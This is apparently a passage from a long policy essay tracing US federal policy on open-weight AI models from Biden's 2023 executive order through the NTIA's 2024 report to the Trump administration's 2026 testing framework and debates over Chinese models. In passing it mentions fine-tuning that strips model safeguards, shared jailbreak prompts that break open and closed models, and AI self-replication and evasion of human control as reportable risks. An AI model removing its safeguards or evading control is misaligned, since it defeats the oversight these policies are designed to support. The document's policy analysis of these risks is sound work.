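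A year without a biological attack would also be only weak evidence that open models are safe. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.7 a year. At that rate, the probability of a year with no biological attack is about 49%. If open models doubled the rate, the probability would still be about 24%. A single attack would likewise be only weak evidence that open models are unsafe.

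### What would change each side's mind

A better trial would randomly assign people to the internet alone, a closed model with its safeguards working, or an open model with its refusals removed. The difference between the last two groups would be the marginal risk of publishing the weights. About 6.6% of Hong and colleagues' internet group finished the core tasks. A trial would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It should also include trained biologists, whom their study excluded.

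If the group with the open model did much better, people who share LeCun's view that the danger is "very widely overstated" would have good reason to accept checks before release. If all three groups did equally badly even with the models of late 2026, supporters of restrictions would have to explain why a somewhat stronger model would change the result. Those supporters should also soften their position if someone found a way to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, since much of their case depends on how easily safeguards can be removed.

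For hacking, records of real attacks would be more useful than a trial. If investigators found that most criminals used closed models through stolen or fake accounts, restricting open weights would do little good. If most used open models for work that closed ones had refused, the case for restrictions would be much stronger. Victims often cannot tell which model attacked them, as Hugging Face could not at first, so AI companies would have to search their records and share what they found.

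## What the Executive Order did about open weights, and whether lobbying explains it

President Biden had almost none of this evidence when he signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. RAND had not yet published its trial of attack plans, and Kapoor and colleagues had yet to set out their six questions about marginal risk. Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models and report back within 270 days, but he did not restrict the models or promise to leave them alone.

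Lobbying may not explain why Biden's Executive Order imposed no licence on open models. Their advocates had spent the summer and autumn warning governments against restrictions, but the order imposed no licence on closed models either. Two of the best-known appeals came out after Biden had signed it, and the outsiders who reportedly helped most with the drafting wanted tighter rules than he adopted.

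### The definition and the duty to report

The order's strictest rules apply to "dual-use foundation models". Section 3(k) of the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defines these as models trained on broad data, generally without human labels, that have at least tens of billions of parameters and are useful in a wide range of contexts. A model must also perform very well, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples of these tasks are helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control.

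A model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards against these uses, so neither OpenAI nor Meta could avoid it by training a model to refuse. This is fair to open developers, but it gives closed developers no credit for safeguards that are harder to remove.

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to make companies report on any such model they were developing or planned to develop. Companies had to describe the training and how they protected it from attack, state who owned and held the weights and how they protected those weights, and provide the results of red-team tests. Until the government had written guidance on testing, they had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

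The order did not stop companies from publishing their models' weights. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that it "doesn't limit what they can develop". He also said it held companies to account for actually doing safety tests, but the text does not clearly require them to run any. Mowshowitz had pointed out in 2023 that a company could comply by reporting that it had run none.

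The duty mostly did not cover fine-tuned models either. In an analysis the day after Biden signed the order, Narayanan and colleagues noted that someone can cheaply fine-tune a published model to behave very differently without having to register the result.

They also found no licensing or liability provisions, and no mention of artificial general intelligence or existential risk. The order still reflects the fears behind those terms. Altman had asked the Senate in May for tests of whether a model can copy itself, and the order's list of tests to report includes self-replication. The definition includes evading human control. Biden's officials wanted the government to be informed about these dangers, whereas Altman had wanted an agency that could refuse or revoke a licence because of them.

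### Llama 2 and the threshold

The drafters chose compute as the trigger because companies could apply it before they knew what a model could do. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better test, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23.

Researchers estimate a language model's training compute with a simple formula:

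operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

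The threshold is about 120 times the computation used to train Llama 2. Meta could have reached it by enlarging the model and the training text in equal proportion, to about 760 billion parameters and 22 trillion tokens, roughly eleven times as many of each. Such a model would have cost between $200 million and $400 million at the price per operation that Seger and colleagues estimated for Llama 2.

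That bears out Mowshowitz's reply to the investors, that a start-up able to train so large a model could afford the paperwork.

Narayanan and colleagues wrote that every open model released by then was well below the threshold. Closed models seem to have been below it too. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, cited researchers who thought that no model yet trained had exceeded it and that GPT-4 was just under it. When Biden signed the order, the duty therefore mattered mainly to companies planning larger models.

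Open developers still had some reason to worry. The Commerce Department could redefine the threshold as often as necessary without asking Congress. Narayanan and colleagues thought the register of large models might lead to licensing or liability, though they could also imagine uses for it compatible with openness.

### The consultation on open weights

Section 4.6 deals with open weights directly. It opens by granting each side its best point: publishing the weights can do a lot for innovation, but it also carries "substantial security risks", because users can strip out a model's safeguards. The head of the NTIA had to ask companies, academics and civil society about three subjects:

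- the risks of people fine-tuning these models or removing their safeguards
- the benefits for innovation and research, including research on AI safety
- voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage the risks and keep the benefits.

The agency then had to send the president a report with recommendations for policy and regulation. Harris and Jaikaran of the Congressional Research Service put the deadline at 26 July 2024.

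Section 4.4 of the order could also have led to a restriction. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to report within 180 days on the kinds of AI model that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to include recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of those models. "Publication" covers open release, and this report was due three months before the NTIA's. The order therefore postponed the decision on open weights and gave developers of open-weight models no assurance about the result.

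The consultation probably covered no open model of 2023, because Section 4.6 applies only to dual-use foundation models. The largest Llama 2 model was big and general enough, but Meta had told the British government that testing the model for help with weapons and cyberattacks produced only marginal findings. The NTIA's task was mostly to ask about models that developers had not yet released.

Narayanan and colleagues noted that the order contained no exemption for open or non-commercial models. They still thought it was good news for openness on balance, because it directed agencies to promote competition and started a pilot programme to give researchers computing power. They also liked its emphasis on protecting the likely targets of an attack, a defence that works whether the attacker uses an open or a closed model. For example, if a company that sells synthetic DNA checks its customers,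 a would-be terrorist has trouble buying the material.

### Six recommendations from RAND

On 19 September 2023, while LeCun was making the case for open models to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Jeff Alstott argued nearly the opposite to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. Alstott was a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) warned that once a developer publishes a whole model online, "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped". He also said that existing models could help people carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. A RAND trial published a few months later gave little support to that claim.

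Alstott made six recommendations. A year later Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND that the order "captures all six", but the texts of the recommendations and the order do not support his claim.

| Recommendation in the testimony | What the order did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report the clusters; the Commerce Department proposes rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models | Partly adopted |
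| Developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them against theft and leaks | Developers report what protection they have | Weaker version adopted |
| Independent assessors review these models before and during training and before release, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report test results; nobody gains the power to hold a model back | Not adopted |
| Companies and public bodies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No equivalent in the order's safety section | Not adopted |
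| Suppliers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | A framework encourages checks, and federally funded researchers must use suppliers that follow it | Weaker version adopted |
| Suppliers screen genetic material above a certain length for signs of a pathogen | The same framework and funding condition, without the suggested length of 50 base pairs | Weaker version adopted |

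The independent review matters most for open weights. Alstott wanted assessors to decide whether a model "or its proliferation" would threaten national security, and he compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The comparison suits open release rather well, because nobody can take back a launch or published weights. An assessor with this power could have let a company sell access to a model while stopping it from publishing the weights. Biden's order told the government to write guidelines for red-teaming and build tools for testing models, but it did not require an independent assessment or let anyone delay a release.

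Cruz could reply that "captures" only means that the order dealt with the same subjects. Even on that generous reading, the safe harbour is a problem for him, because none of the 27 requirements that Harris and Jaikaran counted in the order's section on safety and security creates a safe harbour.

The numbers also differ for computing clusters. Alstott suggested reporting those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, while the order set its reporting threshold at a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's best chip of 2023 could do roughly 1 to 2 × 10^15, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so a cluster would have needed 50,000 to 100,000 of them to reach that threshold. For models, however, the two texts use the same threshold of 10^26.

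### RAND's part in the drafting

People disagree about how much of the order RAND wrote. In his letter, Cruz told Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, that Matheny had openly admitted that RAND helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. But according to the Senate Commerce Committee letter, Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott's team had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. Politico also reported that the team was particularly involved in section 4, which contains both the reporting duty and the consultation on open weights.

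These accounts are compatible if RAND wrote its recommendations as draft text and officials then edited them. Supplying a draft gives an outsider real influence, because officials start from the outsider's wording and need a reason to change it. The shared threshold makes RAND's influence on section 4 easy to believe but doesn't prove it, since 10^26 is a round number just above the largest models of the day and others could have chosen it independently.

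Cruz argued that RAND had close ties to companies that would benefit from the order, and he cited its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico had already described these connections in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and in September Matheny joined the trust that oversees the company. RAND replied that its rules stop any funder from influencing its findings.

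The same article shows that Alstott had wanted licences. In April 2023 he emailed several members of another policy network a detailed licensing plan, meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

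The White House officials who received RAND's suggestions already knew Matheny. According to records that the Washington Examiner obtained and reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House from a Georgetown University think tank. Matheny had been the think tank's founding director, and Open Philanthropy provided almost all its money. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff. The records are about Buchanan's hiring and do not show who wrote which parts of the order.

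These connections explain how people worried about catastrophic risk got a hearing, but not why Biden left open weights alone. If RAND or its donors had controlled the text, it would probably have required a licence or at least Alstott's independent review. The AI companies also may not have wanted what Cruz supposed. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had written in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

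### What the dates rule out

LeCun testified 41 days before Biden signed the order, which gave officials time to take his arguments into account. Meta had also published its statement of support for Llama 2 in July. The Mozilla statement appeared on 31 October, the day after the signing, and the investors' letter followed on 3 November. Neither can have shaped the order's text, but both could have influenced the consultation that followed.

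The signatories had begun arguing their case earlier. Deborah Raji, who signed the Mozilla statement, told Politico before the order that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Meta had its own contact with the White House, having signed the voluntary commitments on 21 July. Buchanan described the order as building on those commitments, which his colleagues had worked out with the companies.

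Academics also advised officials. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that in submissions to policymakers they had "strongly advocated" protecting likely targets, and they were pleased to find the idea throughout the order. They did not claim credit, which would be hard to assign. They favored stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA because such checks do not depend on restricting AI. RAND recommended the same checks alongside restrictions on AI, so either side, or both, may have influenced their inclusion in the order.

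### Why Biden left open weights alone

Biden did not require a licence for any model, so OpenAI and Meta could both release their next models without the government's permission. Open models therefore received no special favour that needs explaining. If anything, the government singled them out by consulting on whether publishing weights called for its own rules.

Limits on presidential power explain much of the order's design. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. He used emergency economic powers for the rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies, and he addressed gene synthesis through conditions on research funding. In each case he went about as far as his existing powers allowed. A licensing agency like the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed would almost certainly have needed a new law from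 Congress.

Buchanan confirmed part of this to the Washington AI Network. He said the government could not make companies disclose their training data to the public or watermark AI-generated content, and that what it could compel was "ultimately a congressional question". He did not say whether it could stop a company from publishing a model's weights. These limits do not fully explain the order's approach to open models, because Biden needed no legal authority to ask Congress to restrict them, and the order included no such request.

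Officials may simply have preferred mild rules. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (December 2024), Buchanan said the administration had tried to "take a light touch on AI, including in the executive order". Donald Trump, who had promised to revoke the order, was weeks from taking office, so Buchanan had a reason to make it sound modest. But the order's text largely supports his description. Its main requirement for AI developers was to provide information, which some chief executives told him had taken about one day of an employee's work.

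Marc Andreessen remembers the White House as much less relaxed. In a clip played on The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), he said he and Ben Horowitz had met senior officials in May 2024. By his account, the officials told them AI would be "only a function of two or three large companies" under government control, and that the days of start-ups publishing code were over.

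Buchanan, Klein's guest, said he had met Andreessen once and discussed competition and start-ups, but he did not know whether it was the same conversation. He pointed to the order's long section on competition. The meeting was seven months after Biden signed the order, so it could not have affected the text. If Andreessen's account is accurate, it suggests that some officials saw the order's mildness as temporary, but the NTIA's report that July suggested otherwise.

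Buchanan gave the most direct explanation later in the same interview, when Klein raised the problem of powerful models that anyone can run at home. Buchanan said officials had wrestled with it and "didn't have an answer when that order was signed". He saw both the attraction and the danger of open weights, so the administration asked for comments.

Buchanan was speaking 16 months later and defending his own work, but his account closely fits the order. Section 4.6 reads like a list of questions from people who had not made up their minds. He described uncertainty rather than a fight between departments, though a consultation is also a convenient way to postpone a fight. His colleagues were also in a hurry. Biden had told them not to move at the government's usual pace. The order gave more than 100 tasks to over 50 federal bodies, and leaving the hard question of open weights unresolved made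 it easier to finish the rest.

### The case for lobbying

Some circumstantial evidence supports the argument that lobbying protected open weights. Meta had a strong interest in the outcome and dealt with the White House in the months beforehand, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, explained its position to senators in September. LeCun and Meta had been promoting the benefits that section 4.6 of the order lists, including safety research by outsiders.

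But officials could have found the same arguments without Meta's help. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who were not Meta's allies, had set out the benefits and dangers of open models in their June letter to Zuckerberg. The order also provided for a consultation, when an exemption would have helped Meta more. Its definition included the words "could be easily modified", which were unhelpful to a company that lets anyone modify its models. Three days after the Mozilla statement came out, the investors complained to Biden about that definition, which suggests that they did not think their side had won.

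Buchanan went further, telling The Ezra Klein Show that in his experience he "never got discrete individual policy lobbying from the labs". He said the leading companies mostly urged the government to prepare for powerful AI and told it they would need a lot of electricity. He added that they had not known the reporting duty was coming and not all of them were happy about it, so he called the charge of regulatory capture "simply not true".

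His denial is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI or Anthropic designed the reporting duty, but it is weaker evidence about Meta and open weights. Klein had asked what the heads of the AI labs wanted, and Buchanan could speak only for himself. Companies could have taken their requests to the Commerce Department, Congress or other White House staff. A company can also influence policy without requesting a particular clause, such as by persuading officials over many months that openness is good for American innovation.

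Showing that lobbying removed a restriction would require evidence that an earlier draft of the order limited open weights. Neither Buchanan's interviews nor Cruz's letter mentions such a draft. Without one, lobbyists could at most have prevented a restriction that officials may never have planned.

It is therefore wrong to credit the order to the Mozilla statement or the investors' letter, and unproven that earlier lobbying by Meta changed the outcome. Meta and LeCun may well have made officials more hesitant, but those officials already had limited powers, preferred mild rules and had no settled view on open weights, so they would probably have ordered a study anyway. There is stronger evidence of RAND's influence, but it explains parts of what Biden adopted, not why the order left out the review that Alstott wanted.

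White House files could change this assessment. A draft from September or October 2023 with a limit on open release, followed by one without it, would show that the limit was considered and dropped. Meeting notes or comments from other departments might then show whether Meta, the Commerce Department or a government lawyer was responsible. The public can start requesting Biden's records under the Presidential Records Act in January 2030, five years after he left office, although some records of advice to the president may stay closed for up to seven more years.

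## The NTIA's answer and federal policy on open weights since

In his order, President Biden directed the NTIA, an agency that mostly works on broadband, radio spectrum and internet policy, to advise him on whether to restrict the release of powerful open-weight models. The agency recommended against restrictions for the time being and proposed a system for spotting dangers early. Donald Trump revoked the order less than six months after its report. His administration has since promoted American open models while arguing about what to do with Chinese ones.

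### The consultation

The NTIA publicly launched its review on 13 December 2023 at an event in Washington hosted by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). Alan Davidson, the agency's head, said the project would seek "policies that promote both safety and allow for broad access to AI tools" (NTIA, 2023). Three months later, CDT joined Mozilla in asking the Commerce Department, which includes the NTIA, to protect open models.

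The formal request for comment appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and gave the public until 27 March to reply. Its background section was friendly to openness. It described what small businesses, universities and scientists could do with open models, and warned that limiting access to a few organisations could hold back innovation. It cited Seger and colleagues, whose paper made the fullest case for caution, on how open models help people with few resources. It also cited research in which the same hostile prompts broke the safeguards of both open and closed models, apparently the work that Mark Surman had described to senators in November.

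The agency received 332 comments and held two public events. One reply was a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo from Mozilla, CDT and others, with nearly 50 signatories. Mozilla (2024) described the signatories as a mix of progressive and market-oriented groups, including science-policy think tanks and campaigners against housing discrimination.

The letter was much more specific than the Mozilla statement of October 2023. Its signatories asked the department to judge open models by their marginal risk, and pointed to research from Stanford and Princeton, probably by Kapoor and colleagues, that had found little evidence of new dangers. Kevin Bankston of CDT said the benefits were "rather clear, while the risks compared to closed models aren't". This is a fair description of the evidence at the time, but an unclear risk may still be large. Kapoor and colleagues had also found one fairly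 clear risk, the use of open image generators to make fake sexual pictures of real women.

The signatories also wanted policy to focus more on how people deploy AI and less on the publication of models. Four months earlier, Surman had told senators to distrust anyone who said AI should be regulated only at the point of use. The two positions are compatible, because a government could make developers share liability for harm without stopping them from publishing weights. But the letter brought Mozilla closer to Andrew Ng and the investors than it had been in the autumn.

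When Mozilla announced the letter, it wrote that companies that kept their models closed and cited fears of misuse had "a clear agenda to stifle competition", but it offered no evidence about their motives. Its complaint about process was more useful. The signatories wanted more than just the national security agencies to develop and vet the policy, and the order had assigned the Department of Homeland Security a separate report on AI and weapons, with its own recommendations on publication.

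### Why the agency recommended no restrictions

The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, four days late. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considers three courses of action:

- Restrict the release of some models. The government could ban a model entirely, require a licence before release, or let the public use it only on the developer's computers.
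- Monitor open and closed models, and build up the staff and knowledge to respond if the danger grows.
- Accept openness, or promote it with subsidies, government purchasing and favourable rules.

The NTIA chose to monitor open models because it found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting them. It also lacked the evidence to rule out restrictions on future models. It thought that limits on publishing weights would burden people who build on open models, and that the government should therefore have significant evidence of danger before imposing them.

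Its other reason was that a ban would stop researchers, regulators and companies from learning about the technology. This was persuasive for the models of 2024, since researchers had learned a great deal from open models and nobody had shown that they enabled a catastrophe. It is less persuasive for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because publishing the weights would be a reckless way to find out whether it could. The report recognises part of this problem, warning that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody has developed or released a dangerous model.

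The agency rejected the third option mainly because a hands-off government would understand less about the risks and have fewer ways to reduce them. Without any limits, a model that created new biological or hacking threats could reach everyone from foreign governments to amateurs. The agency still adopted part of this option in its report, suggesting that government agencies support research on open models while they watch for danger.

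The report's most important choice was to put the burden of proof on those seeking restrictions. The NTIA said officials should consider intervening when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. In 2023, Bengio and Tegmark had instead wanted developers to prove that a powerful system was safe before going ahead. If experts thought a model was probably harmless but could not agree, its developer could usually publish it under the NTIA's approach but not under Bengio and Tegmark's.

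Davidson thought the mood had changed. "A year ago, there was a strong narrative about risk", he told the Associated Press, and about AI systems becoming too powerful. He called the report "a more balanced view" (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*). He did not say who had changed the mood. Advocates of openness had been active, but the NTIA also had research that did not exist in October 2023, including RAND's trial of attack plans and Kapoor and colleagues' paper. Openness also had political support from JD Vance, then Trump's running mate, who backed open-source AI and accused technology executives of seeking rules that would entrench their companies.

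### How the monitoring was meant to work

The NTIA wanted officials to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act on it. For each danger, they would choose one or more indicators, set a threshold for each, and prepare possible responses. Much of the evidence would come from closed models, because what the best closed models can do now is a good predictor of what open models will do later. NTIA's *Recommendations* therefore suggested that the government encourage audits of the strongest closed models, from companies such as OpenAI, and require these audits where the law allowed.

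The agency used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. In a hypothetical case, officials test models on 100 software flaws and set a threshold of 50 successful attacks. In April the best closed model manages 60 and the best open model 20. By July the best open model manages 35. If open models keep improving by five a month, one will reach the threshold in October, six months after the April test. Officials could use that time to warn software companies, make hosting sites withhold such models, or limit access to vetted users. Waiting until an open model scores 50 would be too late, because users would already have copies.

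There may be too little time for this approach to work. The NTIA's study took nine months from the signing of the order, while most later estimates put open models three to seven months behind closed ones. Officials would need to agree on thresholds and responses before a dangerous closed model appeared, and the agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

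Choosing the indicators would also be hard. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model required tens of billions of parameters, yet the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. Some tools for designing proteins or DNA had only hundreds of millions of parameters. The NTIA proposed using compute and size as a first filter, then considering factors such as a model's training data, measured abilities and number of users.

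Crossing a threshold also did not have to lead to limits on weights. The report suggests controlling physical materials where a model could help someone make a dangerous object, and improving email filters against fraud. It mentions export law as one possible basis for restricting weights but leaves the legal questions to others. It also says that restrictions would depend heavily on other countries agreeing to them, which became a more pressing issue once the best open models came from China.

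### What survived the change of president

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued an export rule, mainly about advanced chips, that would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations to identify these models. Openly published weights needed no licence.

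The rule exempted open weights, even though publishing a model gives its capabilities to every rival at once. American export controls generally leave out information that is already public, and the rule was meant to prevent the quiet transfer or theft of secret weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because guarding them would achieve little. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, shortly before companies had to comply with most of it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

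Trump had already revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, which ended the duty to report large models. The NTIA's report had never been binding, since it only advised Biden.

The new administration went further towards openness than the NTIA had. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the government should encourage open-source and open-weight models, while leaving developers to decide whether to release them. It argued that start-ups could use open models without depending on a closed provider, that businesses with sensitive data needed them, and that they might become global standards. LeCun had made a similar argument to this last point before the Senate in 2023. The plan also gave the NTIA the job of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

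Part of the monitoring does exist. The AI Safety Institute, which the NTIA had expected to test leading models, continued under Trump as CAISI, and its comparisons of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with closed American models were the sort of evidence the NTIA had asked for. There is no public sign, however, that the government ever set thresholds for open models or decided how it would respond if a model crossed them.

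### The testing order of June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of a closed model, Mythos, in April 2026 put restrictions back on the agenda. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then floated a system in which the government would approve models much as it approves new medicines. Altman had made a similar proposal in 2023, but he was concerned about machines that could copy themselves, while the Republican White House was worried about hackers.

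Technology executives and some of the president's advisers objected, and the idea was dropped. Trump was due to sign a milder order on 21 May, in front of the heads of leading companies, but the White House withdrew it at the last minute. Under the version he signed on 2 June, developers may choose to give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other partners receive it. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days. CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had already agreed to let CAISI test their models.

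Under the NTIA's plan, Mythos would have been the point from which to measure how long open models took to catch up. If the British estimate that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking held, an open equivalent would arrive between August and November. The order did ask for a classified way to measure hacking ability, which could have supplied the indicator and the threshold, but it did not specify which kinds of model the testing would cover.

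At a July briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the process "also includes open-source scanning", Semafor reported. He probably meant ordinary open-source software, since the order set up a clearing house to find and fix software flaws. An unnamed senior official hinted at further action on Chinese open models, and the start-up Reflection AI was pitching the White House a policy to support American ones.

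### The argument over Chinese models

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 that month made the matter urgent. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) described renewed efforts to keep Chinese models out of American businesses on cybersecurity grounds, and pointed out that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce once people could download the weights.

Officials had considered several narrower options, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). One was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department had weighed putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would largely cut off American access without a licence. Security agencies had discussed advising businesses against using the models.

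The liability rule would be the easiest of the three tools to enforce, because a cloud company has an address and customers. It would cover a bank that rents Kimi K3 from an American cloud provider, but not a hacker running the same weights on private computers. All three tools address the danger that an American business might install a model with hidden faults or come to depend on a Chinese supplier. None deals with the misuse that Seger and colleagues feared.

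In 2023, LeCun had to reassure senators that adversaries would not gain too much from American model weights. By 2026, officials in Washington were more worried about Americans using Chinese models. Supporters of openness could now argue that restricting American open models would leave customers with only Chinese alternatives, though opponents could reply that a national policy of openness had not kept the United States ahead.

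### The letter of July 2026

Nvidia published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on 24 July, while officials were still weighing these measures. Its 25 initial signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026). OpenAI joined within about a day, when Xinhua counted 32 signatories (*Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). Google signed over the weekend.

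Anthropic stayed out but published its own statement against a ban, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) grouped it with Nvidia. The largest American developers therefore agreed that the government should not ban open weights as such, but they still disagreed over how much testing a powerful open model should undergo before release.

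The signatories began with the history of open-source software, as LeCun and Mozilla had in 2023. They repeated the warning that closed models would leave a few providers in control of an important technology, but did not mention extinction. Like Mozilla's signatories, they argued partly against a position few people held, this time that the country should rely "solely on closed models".

The 2026 letter is franker about the risks than the 2023 appeals were. Mozilla's signatories had conceded that criminals could abuse open models, but added that the same was true of proprietary technology. The 2026 letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It also omits the false claim in the investors' letter to Biden that researchers had solved the problem of understanding how models work.

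The safety argument had also shifted since 2023, when it rested mostly on outsiders finding faults in a model. The 2026 signatories still made that claim, but gave more weight to defence against hackers. They argued that hackers would have advanced AI whatever the government did, so defenders needed comparable models they could run themselves. Hugging Face had just used an open model this way after its break-in. This argument is stronger than the comparison with Linux because it does not depend on anyone repairing a published model. It applies far better to hacking than to biology, because having the same model as a terrorist would not give a hospital a vaccine.

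Money was also a larger part of the argument than in 2023. The signatories wrote that businesses should not have to pay "frontier-model prices for every task" and that customers wanted to avoid being locked into one supplier. Few companies had built much on large models by late 2023, so the earlier appeals had been about future start-ups. The letter also addresses distillation, which nobody had needed to argue about in 2023. It defends the practice as a normal way to improve models and asks the government to pursue unlawful copying through narrow legal remedies.

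Mozilla's statement had asked governments for little beyond investment and an open mind. The 2026 signatories wanted computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions". They did not say when a restriction would stop being premature, but they did write about tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a more demanding test than the NTIA's, because the agency had wanted officials to use closed models to predict what open ones would soon be able to do, and to act on those predictions.

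The signatories were also a narrower group than in 2023, when Mozilla had recruited auditors, human-rights campaigners and two serving ministers. The first 25 signatories in 2026 were companies, investors, trade groups and two organisations with roots in open-source software, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. But the letter united groups that had been divided in 2023, when Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz wrote separate appeals and Microsoft then answered the investors by pointing to its president's support for licensing.

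On 27 July, Nvidia followed up with the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members wanted regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", Axios reported. The company also said the world needed both open and closed models.

### Leaving open models out of the tests

On 4 August, White House officials showed companies the framework for the voluntary tests. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it applied only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and did not clearly define either term. The framework also stated that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

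In 2024, the NTIA recommended that the government decide which models should be tested before anyone published their weights. The new framework instead tested only models whose developers could still correct their mistakes. This reverses the usual safety argument, which is that testing before release matters most for weights that nobody can recall.

The exemption had some commercial value. Developers who handed over a closed model, up to 30 days before release, would have to keep it in a secure environment and limit which employees could use it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that companies trying to catch up with the leaders might benefit from avoiding this. The tests were voluntary, but Anthropic had withdrawn two models under government pressure in June, so a company could reasonably doubt how free it was to refuse. But an open developer lost the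 chance to tell a cautious bank that the government had examined its model.

Lobbying could have influenced this decision, since the dates fit, unlike those of the Mozilla statement in 2023. The industry letter came out eleven days before officials presented the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that between those dates, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Nvidia staff attended meetings about the framework where participants discussed open models.

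That makes influence plausible but doesn't prove it. The administration had promised to encourage open models a year earlier, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had publicly championed them. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If Chan was right, some officials already held the view that LeCun and the investors had pressed on their predecessors, so Nvidia had less need to persuade them.

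The exemption may not have lasted. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. That threshold would make sense, because a weaker open model adds little to what people can already download. But the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't easily check whether officials made the change. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested a copy under freedom of information law.

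### Decisions in the autumn of 2026

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its own service to make copying harder, and said it had cut by at least 90% the amount of its models' reasoning that others could extract. Sacks suggested that such defences reduced the need for the government to step in.

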